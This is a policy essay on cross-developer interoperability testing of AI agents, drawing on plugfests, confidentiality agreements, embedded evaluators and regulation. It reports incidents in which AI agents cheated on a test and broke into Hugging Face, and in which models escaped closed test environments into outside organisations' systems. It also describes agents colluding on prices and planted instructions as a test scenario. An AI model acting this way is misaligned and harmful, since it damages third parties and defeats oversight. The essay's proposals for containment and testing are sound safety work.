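One objection to this design is that testing agents in pairs doesn't show how they behave in larger groups. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, apparently with one model at a time. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A test with one buyer and one seller couldn't reveal this, because the buyer has no competing offer to wait for.

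Larger groups can also make ordinary miscoordination worse. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested Other-Play agents on three-player Hanabi. They scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, a gap of more than 6 points, compared with about 2 for the best two-player version. The paper's own method almost closed the gap, scoring 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play. It scored about three points higher than Other-Play in cross-play but more than three points lower in self-play, so a developer who tests only in self-play would not choose it.

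Testing every group quickly becomes impractical. With six developers, adding a third role, such as a delivery company's agent, raises the number of combinations from 36 to 216. The organisers could sample groups at random instead, but how well that works depends on how many particular developers' agents must be present to trigger a fault. Six developers form 20 different groups of three. If a fault appears whenever A and B meet, whoever the third developer is, it affects four groups, and a random sample of five groups has a 72% chance of including at least one. If the fault needs A, B and C together, the chance is only 25%.

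Results from a small sample of line-ups can be unreliable. Organisers of a simulated RoboCup league, who could run as many games as they liked, needed to test roughly half of all possible line-ups before the results stabilised. Sampled groups are still worth running, but mainly to find common problems, such as agents rushing to accept a first offer.

### Frequent releases, prompts and tools

An annual event would also be too slow for agents that change every few weeks. The best solution is to run the tests all year, as the QUIC teams do with their matrix. If a developer changes only its purchasing agent, only one row of six cells needs retesting. Running each scenario thirty times in each cell would take 3,600 episodes, few enough to run before every release. The companies' engineers could still meet once or twice a year to work on failures that nobody can explain from the logs.

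A harder problem is that the fault may lie outside the model. A software firm that serves restaurants might rent a model from a developer, then add its own prompt and tools. The developer's standard agent could pass every test while the firm's version fails. In the negotiation competition, all the agents ran on one model, and the prompts alone made some friendly and others domineering. Even trivial changes in wording can matter. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, the GPT models chose the safe option more often, although the game was the same.

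The event should therefore test whole agents, with the prompts and tools that customers will get. When a pair of agents fails, the testers can change one part at a time. If the failure disappears when the purchasing agent gets a plain prompt, the original prompt probably contributed. If the failure remains, they can try another model with the original prompt. No event can cover every restaurant's prompt, so the firms that write them would need to run some of the scenarios themselves.

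### When agents cooperate too well

Developers who want good cross-play scores will make their agents more accommodating, and that can be bad for customers. One risk is collusion. Suppose two wholesalers' agents bid for the restaurant's order. Each could make a profit at €33, but both have learned to avoid upsetting other agents, so neither undercuts the other's usual price of €45. The restaurant pays 36% more than it should, but the task still counts as a success because the flour arrives on time.

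The design so far would miss this because it never puts two sellers in the same scenario. The organisers should add scenarios with rival sellers. Since they set the wholesalers' costs, they know roughly what a competitive price would be and can record a harm verdict when the bids stay far above it.

A high price alone doesn't prove collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that trading behaviour differs substantially across model families and market roles, and it treats collusion as only one of several possible reasons for an inefficient market. An agent may just be bad at setting prices. To check, the testers could replace one seller with a simple program that always bids €33. If the remaining agent then lowers its price, it can compete and was probably holding back before. This test works even if the agents never exchanged a message about prices, whereas searching the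 logs for suspicious messages would find nothing in that case.

An agent can also trust a single partner too much. The Concordia organisers included some characters who offered no real opportunity to cooperate, to see whether the entrants' agents would adapt. An event for commercial agents should also include a sales agent that invents a certificate or hides instructions in its price list, and should fail any agent that cooperates with it.

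## Neutral hosts and confidentiality

In the six-developer event proposed above, each developer's agents would have 12,000 conversations with each competitor's agents (2 pairings × 20 scenarios × 300 runs). A developer that recorded all of them would have 60,000 transcripts involving its competitors' unreleased agents. Few companies would agree to that without rules on who may see and use the records and a host they trusted to enforce them. Plugfest organisers have been writing such rules for years, and several of their contracts are public.

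### What companies sign

A company with an unfinished product needs to know that competitors won't publicise its failures. According to ETSI's *How to organize a Plugtest Event?*, nobody may attend until all parties have signed a non-disclosure agreement. ETSI's *NG eCall Plugtests 2026* gives the terms for an event in Ljubljana that tested equipment for emergency calls from cars. Companies could announce that they had attended but had to keep the results confidential. Regulators and network operators could come just to watch, but vendors couldn't. The restriction on vendors is fair, because a company that sees its competitors' bugs should have to risk showing its own.

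Similarly, participants in the Bluetooth SIG's UnPlugFests must bring a prototype or support one that is already registered, according to the SIG's *UPF Testing*. The SIG's *Member Event Participation Agreement* (2019) treats test results as the SIG's confidential information and prototype details as the owner's. It also bars companies from using their attendance in advertising, which ETSI allows.

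IHE publishes only successes, and it limits how companies can advertise them. Under the rules in IHE's *Connectathon Results*, a company may say that it has "completed Connectathon testing" of particular profiles. If it calls this "certification" or compares itself with other vendors, IHE may remove its name from the official list. Under *Final Reminders for Connectathon Participants* (2007), the monitors, who see everyone's failures, must not discuss them outside the event. IHE-Europe's *From Vienna to Brussels* counts 43 monitors and 48 vendors at the 2025 event.

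The University of New Hampshire's interoperability laboratory, UNH-IOL, grew out of the FDDI dispute of 1988. Its *Usage Agreement Document* (2018) requires annual members to leave a product at the laboratory for at least 18 months so that others can test with it, though a company with a prototype can wait until the product is released. Other members can reach the product only through a network interface, and only the laboratory's staff may handle it. A company may publish its own results, but it generally needs a written agreement before it can release anything negative about another company. It also may not claim to be the first or only company to pass a test.

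| Host | Results | What a company may advertise | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI (Ljubljana, 2026) | Confidential | That it attended | Partly the EU and EFTA, a group of four other European countries; free for vendors |
| Bluetooth SIG | Confidential | Nothing about the event | Free to attend in Shenzhen in 2025 |
| IHE | Published if the company completed the tests | "Completed Connectathon testing" | Participants |
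| UNH-IOL | Each company may release its own | "UNH-IOL tested", with the date and exact versions | Members and other customers |

These contracts give a company little compensation if the host makes a mistake. As far as the law allows, the Bluetooth SIG limits its liability to the price of attendance or $100, whichever is greater, so a company whose prototype leaked at a free event could recover at most $100 from the SIG. UNH-IOL warns members that it can't guarantee sensitive information will be protected. It employs more than 100 students, and members can recruit them, so a student who tests one company's router might later work for a competitor. Companies still use these hosts, presumably because a host that leaked secrets would soon lose its customers.

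### Scheduling and fees

A host also has to divide its time fairly. UNH-IOL takes bookings in the order they arrive, but a member can't make a new reservation until its current one has begun. This stops a company from booking every week before a competitor's launch. The rule somewhat favours richer companies, because UNH-IOL lets a company buy several memberships and hold a slot with each.

The cost of hosting can be modest. For the mission-critical event in May 2026, *Terms of Reference* (Arora, 2025) set a maximum of €26,000 for outside experts to write tests, support preparations and help with the report. That is about €670 for each of the 39 organisations in the equipment lists, though it excludes the work of ETSI's own staff. IHE-Europe (2017) charged participants €3,950 for each system they tested. UNH-IOL gets all its funding from industry, and one of its groups charged members $20,000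 a year, according to eWeek. By comparison, running the models for the six-developer event would cost about $18,000 per company on the earlier assumptions.

Companies can pay for a host without controlling it if no single company provides too much of its income. If six developers contributed equally and one left over a bad result, the host would lose about 17% of its income, while a host with only one customer would lose all of it.

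### What an agent gives away

The transcripts of an agent's conversations can reveal what a company is planning. If a sales agent reorganises deliveries across twelve warehouses to save one order, competitors who read the transcript learn what the company's next product can do months before launch. A competitor could also use 12,000 conversations to train its own model in the same skill.

An agreement that bans only disclosure wouldn't prevent this, because a company can train a model on transcripts without showing them to anyone. Some plugfest agreements restrict use as well. BACnet International's *Non-disclosure Agreement Policy*, which covers events for a building-controls standard, allows participants to use confidential information only at the event and only for testing. IHE's *Non disclosure Agreement* (2011) bans any commercial use of what a company learns from other participants.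 An agreement for AI agents should explicitly forbid training on the transcripts.

Confidentiality would be hard to enforce. IHE makes an exception for information that a company can prove it developed independently. But if a competitor's next model bargained in a familiar way, its developer might not know whether the habit came from the transcripts or from the rest of the training data. Releasing fewer transcripts would be safer. If 5% of the conversations failed and the host released only those, each developer would get 600 per competitor instead of 12,000.

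A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are much more sensitive than a prototype phone. A competitor that takes the phone apart still has to design and manufacture its own, while one that copies the weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it.

UNH-IOL, BACnet International and IHE-Europe (in its terms for a 2018 event) all limit confidentiality to five years. That is far longer than necessary for an agent's ordinary messages, because a competitor can buy access to the agent as soon as it goes on sale. But the weights, the company's prompt and the agent's internal reasoning may remain secret after launch, so the host should protect those most carefully.

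### Where the agents run

The simplest arrangement is remote access, in which each developer keeps its model on its own servers while the host passes messages between the agents and runs the dummy warehouse. This resembles UNH-IOL's rule that members reach each other's products only through a network interface. The weights never leave the developer, but the host can't easily tell which model is answering, so a developer could enter a stronger model than the one it plans to sell. It could also record the hidden scenarios as they arrive and use them to prepare for the next event.

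The host could instead run all the agents in a secure facility. It would know exactly which version it had tested, and developers wouldn't see the scenarios. But it would hold the weights of six competitors' models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. I doubt that the largest developers would accept that risk for an interoperability test.

Either arrangement can use redacted logs. After a failure, each developer's private report would include the messages both agents sent but leave out the other agent's prompt, reasoning and tool calls. Each developer could compare the messages with its own agent's full records. In the "Thursday works" example, the two developers would have to talk to find out where their agents' interpretations differed, but neither would need to reveal its prompt.

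| Arrangement | Host sees | Agent's own developer sees | Partner's developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Messages and actions in the test systems, but not the weights | Everything its agent receives, including the scenarios | All messages sent to its agent |
| Secure facility | Everything, including the weights | Only what the host releases | Only what the host releases |
| Redacted logs from a secure facility | Everything | Full records of its own agent's failures | Only the messages from those failures |

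Remote access seems the best choice for agents that are close to release. The host sees some messages that the developers would soon be sending to customers anyway, and it can write new scenarios each time. To check that the model it tested is the one that was released, the host could repeat a sample of the tests on the public version after launch. If the agent did much worse, its developer would need to explain why.

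### Competition law

Competition law still applies when companies meet to fix technical problems. ETSI tells its members that its status as a recognised European standards body doesn't exempt them or ETSI from that law. Bluetooth SIG (2023) forbids members from using its meetings to reach any understanding that restrains trade, even an informal one. The SIG describes its rules as precautionary and possibly stricter than the law, and members need its lawyers' approval before departing from them.

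UNH-IOL's agreement states that the companies involved intend to comply with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, a US law on joint research. It also stresses that membership is voluntary and open to all. Openness would be important for an agent event too. If the six largest developers tested together and refused to admit a seventh, their agents could end up working well with each other and badly with the seventh developer's agent.

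The riskiest conversations would probably happen after the tests. If several pairs of agents fail because they interpret "hold" differently, the developers can reasonably ask the protocol's authors to define the word. But if the developers agree that none of their purchasing agents will ask for a discount, because haggling causes too many failures, they may have agreed to keep their customers' prices high. An agreement to delay their next releases until the tests improve could raise similar questions, even if the motive is safety. The host should have a lawyer review any proposed common rule, and should keep release dates and real prices out of the discussions.

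### Embedded evaluators

AI companies have recently started to give outsiders much deeper access than a plugfest would need. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei wanted the evaluators to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

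Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving this access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything itself because some of the information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. ETSI handles Plugtest results similarly.

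OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

The role Amodei described involves examining one company at a time, not connecting its agents to a competitor's, so even a thorough embedded evaluator could miss the different meanings of "Thursday works". However, METR now has agreements with both companies and could propose a test that connects their agents without building a new relationship with either.

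Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Engineers at a test event need to know in advance what they may discuss, because an engineer who fears for her job will probably say nothing about a bug. The companies should write those terms into their agreement with the host.

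### When a test reaches outsiders

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show that a host also has to protect people who did not agree to take part. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the Internet from test environments that were supposed to be closed, and then entered the real systems of outside organisations.

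A test of flour orders is much less dangerous than a test of hacking skills, and its agents don't need to reach the open Internet. But a shared event would put several companies' agents in one environment, so one mistake by the host could expose outsiders to all of them. The host should ask someone who didn't build the environment to confirm that it is closed, and to confirm it again whenever the set-up changes. The host should also be able to stop every agent immediately, without first asking six companies for permission.

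Plugfests are most useful when vendors bring early prototypes, but an early version of an agent may lack some safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. So an event just before release can't replace checks inside the company. If developers want to bring earlier versions, the host should give those agents fewer permissions and watch them more closely.

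The usual confidentiality terms would also need an exception. IHE can reasonably keep it confidential that a ward system couldn't send a document, but if an agent enters a hospital's real computers during a test, the hospital has to know at once. IHE's agreement allows disclosures that the law requires, but a host shouldn't have to wait for lawyers to decide whether the law requires one. The developers should agree beforehand that the host may notify anyone affected and give them the relevant records.

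A $100 limit on liability may be acceptable to companies that chose to attend a free event, but the hospital never signed the contract. The developers and the host should also settle in advance who would pay for any damage, and probably buy insurance.

### Who could be the host

METR has the strongest technical case for hosting. It investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another non-profit, and was looking into Anthropic's incidents. The main objection is that it may not be independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that it is also too small to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

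These are serious objections to METR as a regulator, but they matter less for a host that checks whether the flour arrived and sends both developers the same report. Developers would mainly worry that METR was closer to a competitor, and they could reduce that risk by having a second organisation review disputed results.

A contractor such as Accenture could provide more staff, but its commercial ties are a bigger problem. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI would have good reason to object if Accenture ran a test between OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's.

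Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, don't sell competing agents and don't need to depend on developers' fees. But a company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to a foreign government, or to any government that might later regulate it. ETSI lets regulators observe if they sign the same agreement as everyone else, which is a useful precedent, although companies would probably want a written limit on what officials could do with the results.

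Standards bodies and university laboratories have the most experience getting competitors to test together. ETSI already has the contracts and scheduling software, and it can report faults to the people who maintain a standard. UNH-IOL already runs tests all year, which would suit agents that change every few weeks. Neither has an obvious advantage in judging how language models behave, which is difficult even for specialists. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says that moving from one model to several agents adds many more sources of variation, and calls the result "a mess".

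Splitting the work may be most practical. A standards body or university laboratory could handle the contracts, schedules and reports, and hire METR or a similar group to write the scenarios and check the results, much as ETSI hires outside experts for its Plugtests. With remote access, neither organization would need to hold any developer's model weights.

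## Who could require the tests

ETSI or UNH-IOL could invite six developers to test their agents together, but neither could require them to take part. Companies join such tests to protect their reputation, use a trademark, satisfy a customer or obey the law.

### From reputation to court orders

Reputation is the weakest of these pressures. It works only when results are public and an audience cares about them, as with the scores browser makers share. An agent event run under plugfest rules would keep failures confidential, which would remove most of this pressure, though the host could still publish a list of who attended.

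A trademark licence is stronger because the owner can withdraw it, but it works only if buyers look for the mark. "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" has had more than twenty years to become known. Buyers would not recognise a new mark for tested agents at first, and developers could ignore it until customers began to ask for it.

A large buyer can refuse agents that haven't passed the tests, as mobile operators do with uncertified phones. This works if vendors need that buyer's business and if buyers agree on one test, since selling to ten buyers with ten different tests would be very expensive. Public procurement works the same way, but the test has to exist before a government can name it in a tender, and procurement rules affect only companies that want government contracts.

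A statute can require testing from companies that would not volunteer for it. It needs a clear definition of the products it covers, someone competent to judge the results, and a penalty large enough to matter to a large company. A court order usually binds only one company, and someone has to bring a case first. But the court can specify what that company must do and keep the case open until the company complies.

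### Microsoft's protocols

The American antitrust case United States v. Microsoft shows how long that can take. The final judgment required Microsoft to make its communications protocols available to developers of competing server software. With a good description of the messages Windows computers exchange with servers, a competitor could build a server for those computers.

CRN's *U.S., Massachusetts Increase Pressure On Microsoft To Open Up Technical Info* reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,000 pages since August 2002. But according to IT World Canada's *MS Antitrust*, the authorities found the company behind schedule. They also reported that it planned to use a file format that readers could not annotate and could open only in Microsoft's browser.

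A technical committee working with the government ran a prototype project and a validation project, which together were meant to ensure that the documents were "complete, accurate, and usable", according to Justia's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. MICROSOFT CORPORATION* (2006). The prototype project tested the documents by using them to build software. If they left out something essential, the engineers would get stuck in the same place as a competitor.

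Microsoft agreed to a different check, according to a Justice Department report to the court. The company would use the documents to write parsers, programs that read a recorded message and identify each part. It would run the parsers on real network traffic, correct any errors in the parsers and the documents, and repeat until the parsers seemed accurate. It would then test them on the traffic from its final tests of new Windows products.

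The two methods find different faults. If a document lists a field as two bytes long and Windows sends four, the parser will misread everything after that field. But because a parser only reads messages, it can work perfectly even if the document leaves out when a server should send a particular message or what to do if no reply comes. Someone who tries to build a server will soon need that information.

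In both projects, Windows was the golden unit. When a document and Windows disagreed, Microsoft corrected the document, whereas a standards body might have asked it to change Windows. Competitors' customers already owned Windows, so an accurate description of its quirks was more useful than a cleaner protocol.

Progress was slow. The Justice Department told the court that by 2006 the government was worried Microsoft could not turn the committee's findings into better documents in reasonable time. Microsoft also offered licensees the source code of its Windows server software at no extra cost. The government called this constructive, but source code is a poor substitute for a specification because it shows everything the program does without separating what other products depend on from what Microsoft could change at any time.

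The judgment was due to expire in autumn 2007. According to Channel Insider's *Court Asked to Modify Final Judgement Against Microsoft*, the parties asked the court to extend it to 2009, and Microsoft agreed not to oppose a further extension to November 2012. The company started to rewrite the documents, and the committee was still monitoring that work in 2008. Microsoft also wrote documents about how several protocols interact in complicated situations, which separate descriptions of each protocol could easily miss.

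The government eventually declared the documents "substantially complete", according to CodeGuru's *DoJ May OK Microsoft to Collect Protocol Royalties*. Microsoft could then end a temporary credit to licensees and resume collecting royalties. The royalties were small, so ending court supervision was probably a greater incentive.

That finding covered the documents and did not certify any competitor's server. A licensee could still misread a correct page or write a bad program. The order gave competitors what they needed to build compatible products, but left the building and testing to them.

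### WhatsApp and the iPhone

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets obligations for "gatekeepers", large companies whose services other businesses rely on to reach customers. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Reuters' *Apple loses challenge against EU's rules over App Store, iPhone rules*.

Under the Act, WhatsApp must let its European users exchange messages with people on other apps. Its owner, Meta, provides the interface, but the other company must build its own side of the connection, according to the German report *WhatsApp startet mit der Integration von Drittanbieter-Chats*. At launch, only two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, had signed up. Signal and Threema, which the Act does not require to take part, refused over security and privacy concerns, according to Avaz's *WhatsApp sada omogućava korisnicima iz EU slanje poruka na neke druge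 aplikacije*. Meta could therefore comply with the Act even though most users still had nobody new to message.

The connection was also incomplete. Punto Informatico's *WhatsApp* reports that people could exchange text, photos, videos, voice messages and documents, but not stickers or disappearing messages. Group chats were delayed because, according to Meta, its partners did not yet support them.

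Punto Informatico also describes a problem that a test of message delivery would miss. If Anna blocks Marco on WhatsApp, Marco can write to her from a connected app until she blocks him there too. The message arrives intact and both apps work as designed, but connecting them means that Anna has blocked only Marco's WhatsApp account, when she presumably thought she had blocked Marco himself.

Apple's obligations include letting other companies' earbuds and smartwatches work with the iPhone. In July 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and iOS, the iPhone's operating system. A separate challenge, to a 2025 decision that forced Apple to open iOS to outside developers, was still pending, according to Engadget's *Apple loses legal fight over its App Store 'gatekeeper' status in Europe*. Even if Apple loses that case too, earbud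 makers will have access to the iPhone's features but will still have to test whether their earbuds stay connected in crowded places such as trains.

In a third European case, which involves AI directly, the European Commission ordered Meta in June 2026 to give competing AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The order was a temporary measure during an antitrust investigation, separate from the Digital Markets Act, and The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reported that Meta would appeal. The deadline could be so short because Meta had to restore access it had blocked, as Moon (2026) makes clear in *EU orders Meta to stop blocking rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. Microsoft, by contrast, had to explain protocols that it had never properly documented for outsiders.

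Suppose the wholesaler's sales agent reaches restaurants through WhatsApp. The Commission's order could help the agent get onto the platform, but it wouldn't settle what "Thursday works" means.

### What governments ask of AI developers

In February 2026 the American government's standards institute, NIST, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned that without reliable and interoperable agents, innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The initiative's guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

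The most relevant result so far is a list of ten principles for agent identity, published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). The principles build on a paper that drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

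These principles would have helped the architecture firm that paid for a room it didn't need. The firm could have seen which agent made the charge and whose authority it claimed. It could also have required a person's approval to spend €480. But the venue's agent would still not have known that "Book it" meant "hold it".

NIST plans to demonstrate the principles with commercially available products in its laboratory, then publish a guide with working examples. If the demonstration includes agents from several developers, it could become the closest thing to a government plugfest for agents. A few flour orders would be fairly easy to add.

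NIST has two other projects that could contribute. In July it launched a platform that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The same approach could keep test scenarios hidden from agent developers. In October NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these cover agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' rules, so they probably would not cover a misunderstanding between two obedient agents.

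Some people think NIST is too slow. Phipps, a critic quoted in an article on longform.social, points out that NIST's earlier AI risk framework took about two years, during which generative AI changed completely. He mocked the new initiative because its first concrete product was a listening session. NIST went further than that eight months after the launch, when it released a list of ten principles. But it acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, so a law requiring all of them today would be premature.

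Voluntary guidance can become compulsory later. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, expects the standards to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* advises companies to watch whether they also influence the detailed rules under the EU's AI Act. Anything NIST leaves out could then matter a great deal, because buyers who copy the guidance into contracts would leave it out too.

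The White House took a different approach in September 2026 with its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

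All four layers cover one company at a time. The accord also leaves the choice of auditor and method open, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor could therefore connect a developer's agent to a competitor's but wouldn't have to, and two auditors might use methods too different to compare.

Crowell & Moring also mentions state laws and a bill in Congress.

| Measure | What it covers | Legal force |
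|---|---|---|
| NIST's identity principles | Whom an agent acts for and what it may access | Voluntary |
| NIST's incident practices | Agents that break their operators' rules during training or tests | Voluntary |
| White House accord | One developer's controls, with an outside auditor | Voluntary |
| Illinois law | Safety audits | State law |
| New California laws | A process for validating AI auditors | State law |
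| FRONTIER Act | Risk management, governance and independent evaluation | Bill in Congress |

None of these appears to require a developer to test its agents with a competitor's. The accord comes closest to providing for such tests, because the six companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and could adopt a joint test there. They would need good legal advice, because Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

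The administration could also propose something stronger. On 4 October the president announced a group of senior officials who will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February 2027. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law over time.

### Buyers with leverage

Customers could act sooner than legislators. A cloud company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could refuse to list a purchasing agent until its developer had tested it with the most popular sales agents. The marketplace would need enough customers that developers would run the tests rather than stay out. If it also sold its own agents, it would need to let a neutral host run the test, because otherwise it could set a standard that favored them.

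Payment networks could be more effective with a narrower rule. If a network had required every payment request from an agent to state whether the customer had authorised a hold or a purchase, the venue's agent would at least have had to look for a clear answer before charging the firm. Networks have a direct interest in avoiding disputed charges, but much less interest in delivery times, such as whether the flour arrives on Thursday morning or evening.

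An insurer could offer a discount for agents that do well in the test. Suppose a restaurant chain's agent places 10,000 orders a year and each failed order costs €50. If 2% of orders fail, the insurer can expect €10,000 in claims, and if 0.5% fail, €2,500. If agents that do well in the test fail at the lower rate, the insurer could discount their cover by up to €7,500 without losing money. To justify the discount, it would need evidence that these agents cause fewer claims, which may take years to collect for a new product.

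An ordinary customer can require the tests in its contract with a vendor. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 saw a need for stronger terms on vendors' responsibilities and on who must report an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A hospital group could require a vendor to provide results from testing its agent with the agents of the group's three largest suppliers. A single restaurant lacks that bargaining power and would have to rely on terms that larger customers had won.

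### Should a law require the tests?

The best argument for a law is that the developer whose participation matters most may have the least reason to take part. Suppose one developer runs 60% of both purchasing and sales agents, and four others run 10% each. If buyers and sellers meet at random, 60% of orders involve agents from two different developers. The dominant developer is on one side of 80% of those orders (48% of all orders). If it stays away, an event for the other four covers only the remaining 20%.

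A dominant developer may be content to stay away from testing events, because smaller companies have to make their agents work with its agents anyway. Buyers can't easily threaten to leave a supplier with 60% of the market. A law could require such a developer to make its agents available for testing, much as Microsoft was required to document its protocols.

The cost of a broad mandate could be hard on small developers. Under the assumptions used for the six-developer event, a seventh developer would add 13 pairings (49 − 36), or 78,000 episodes, at a cost of $39,000. If it then updated one of its agents every week and ran 30 trials per scenario with each partner, it would spend another $2,100 a week, or about $109,000 a year. Fees can also defeat the purpose of an open interface. A critic quoted by CRN complained that Microsoft's protocol programme required $50,000 in advance and another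 $100,000 to speed up an application, which few small companies could afford.

A narrower law would avoid most of this by requiring only the largest developers to take part and to pay for running their own agents. A small developer could then choose to test only with the dominant developer. That would take two pairings, or 1,200 episodes for a first check, and cost about $600 even if the small developer paid for both sides.

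Established companies might also shape the test to suit themselves. If the accord's six signatories wrote it, they could easily treat their agents' shared habits as correct. A newcomer's agent that asks "Is that a confirmed booking?" might then lose points for sending an unnecessary message. A duty to admit competitors doesn't always prevent this. Apple has to allow competing browser engines on iPhones in Europe, but it sets the pass mark they must meet.

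The law could make an organisation that builds no agents responsible for writing the scenarios, and require it to admit any developer and to publish old scenarios with the reasons for each verdict. This is only a partial answer, because much of the expertise is inside the large companies. The organisation would still depend on their engineers for advice and would have to routinely refuse some of it.

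The protocols may not be ready for mandatory tests. Both A2A and MCP changed so much in 2026 that a law passed in 2025 that named their formats would have required companies to keep using obsolete ones. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, favours industry-led standards and rules that depend on risk and context, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

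A statute on AI agents should leave out formats, but it could still require developers to test current versions. The test method could be left to a body that can revise it every few months. The judgment against Microsoft imposed a similar duty. It required an accurate description of the protocols that Windows used, while still allowing Windows to change.

A strict duty may also delay products. Apple has blamed the Digital Markets Act for the indefinite delay of its Siri AI assistant in the EU. It is hard to tell how much of that delay comes from the law and how much from Apple's wish to change it, but European customers have to wait either way. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting companies release products while the tests continue, except for tasks such as ordering medicines, where a failure could injure someone.

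A compulsory test might make people trust agents too much. A restaurant manager who sees a government-backed badge may stop checking her orders, even though a pass covers only the partners, kinds of order and model version in the test.

The law could require developers to publish results by partner, task and version in place of a badge. Many restaurant managers would never read these results, but the insurers and marketplaces that deal with thousands of restaurants probably would. The law should also keep developers responsible for losses even if their agents passed the test, because a developer that could use the certificate as a defence would have less reason to look for faults the test missed.
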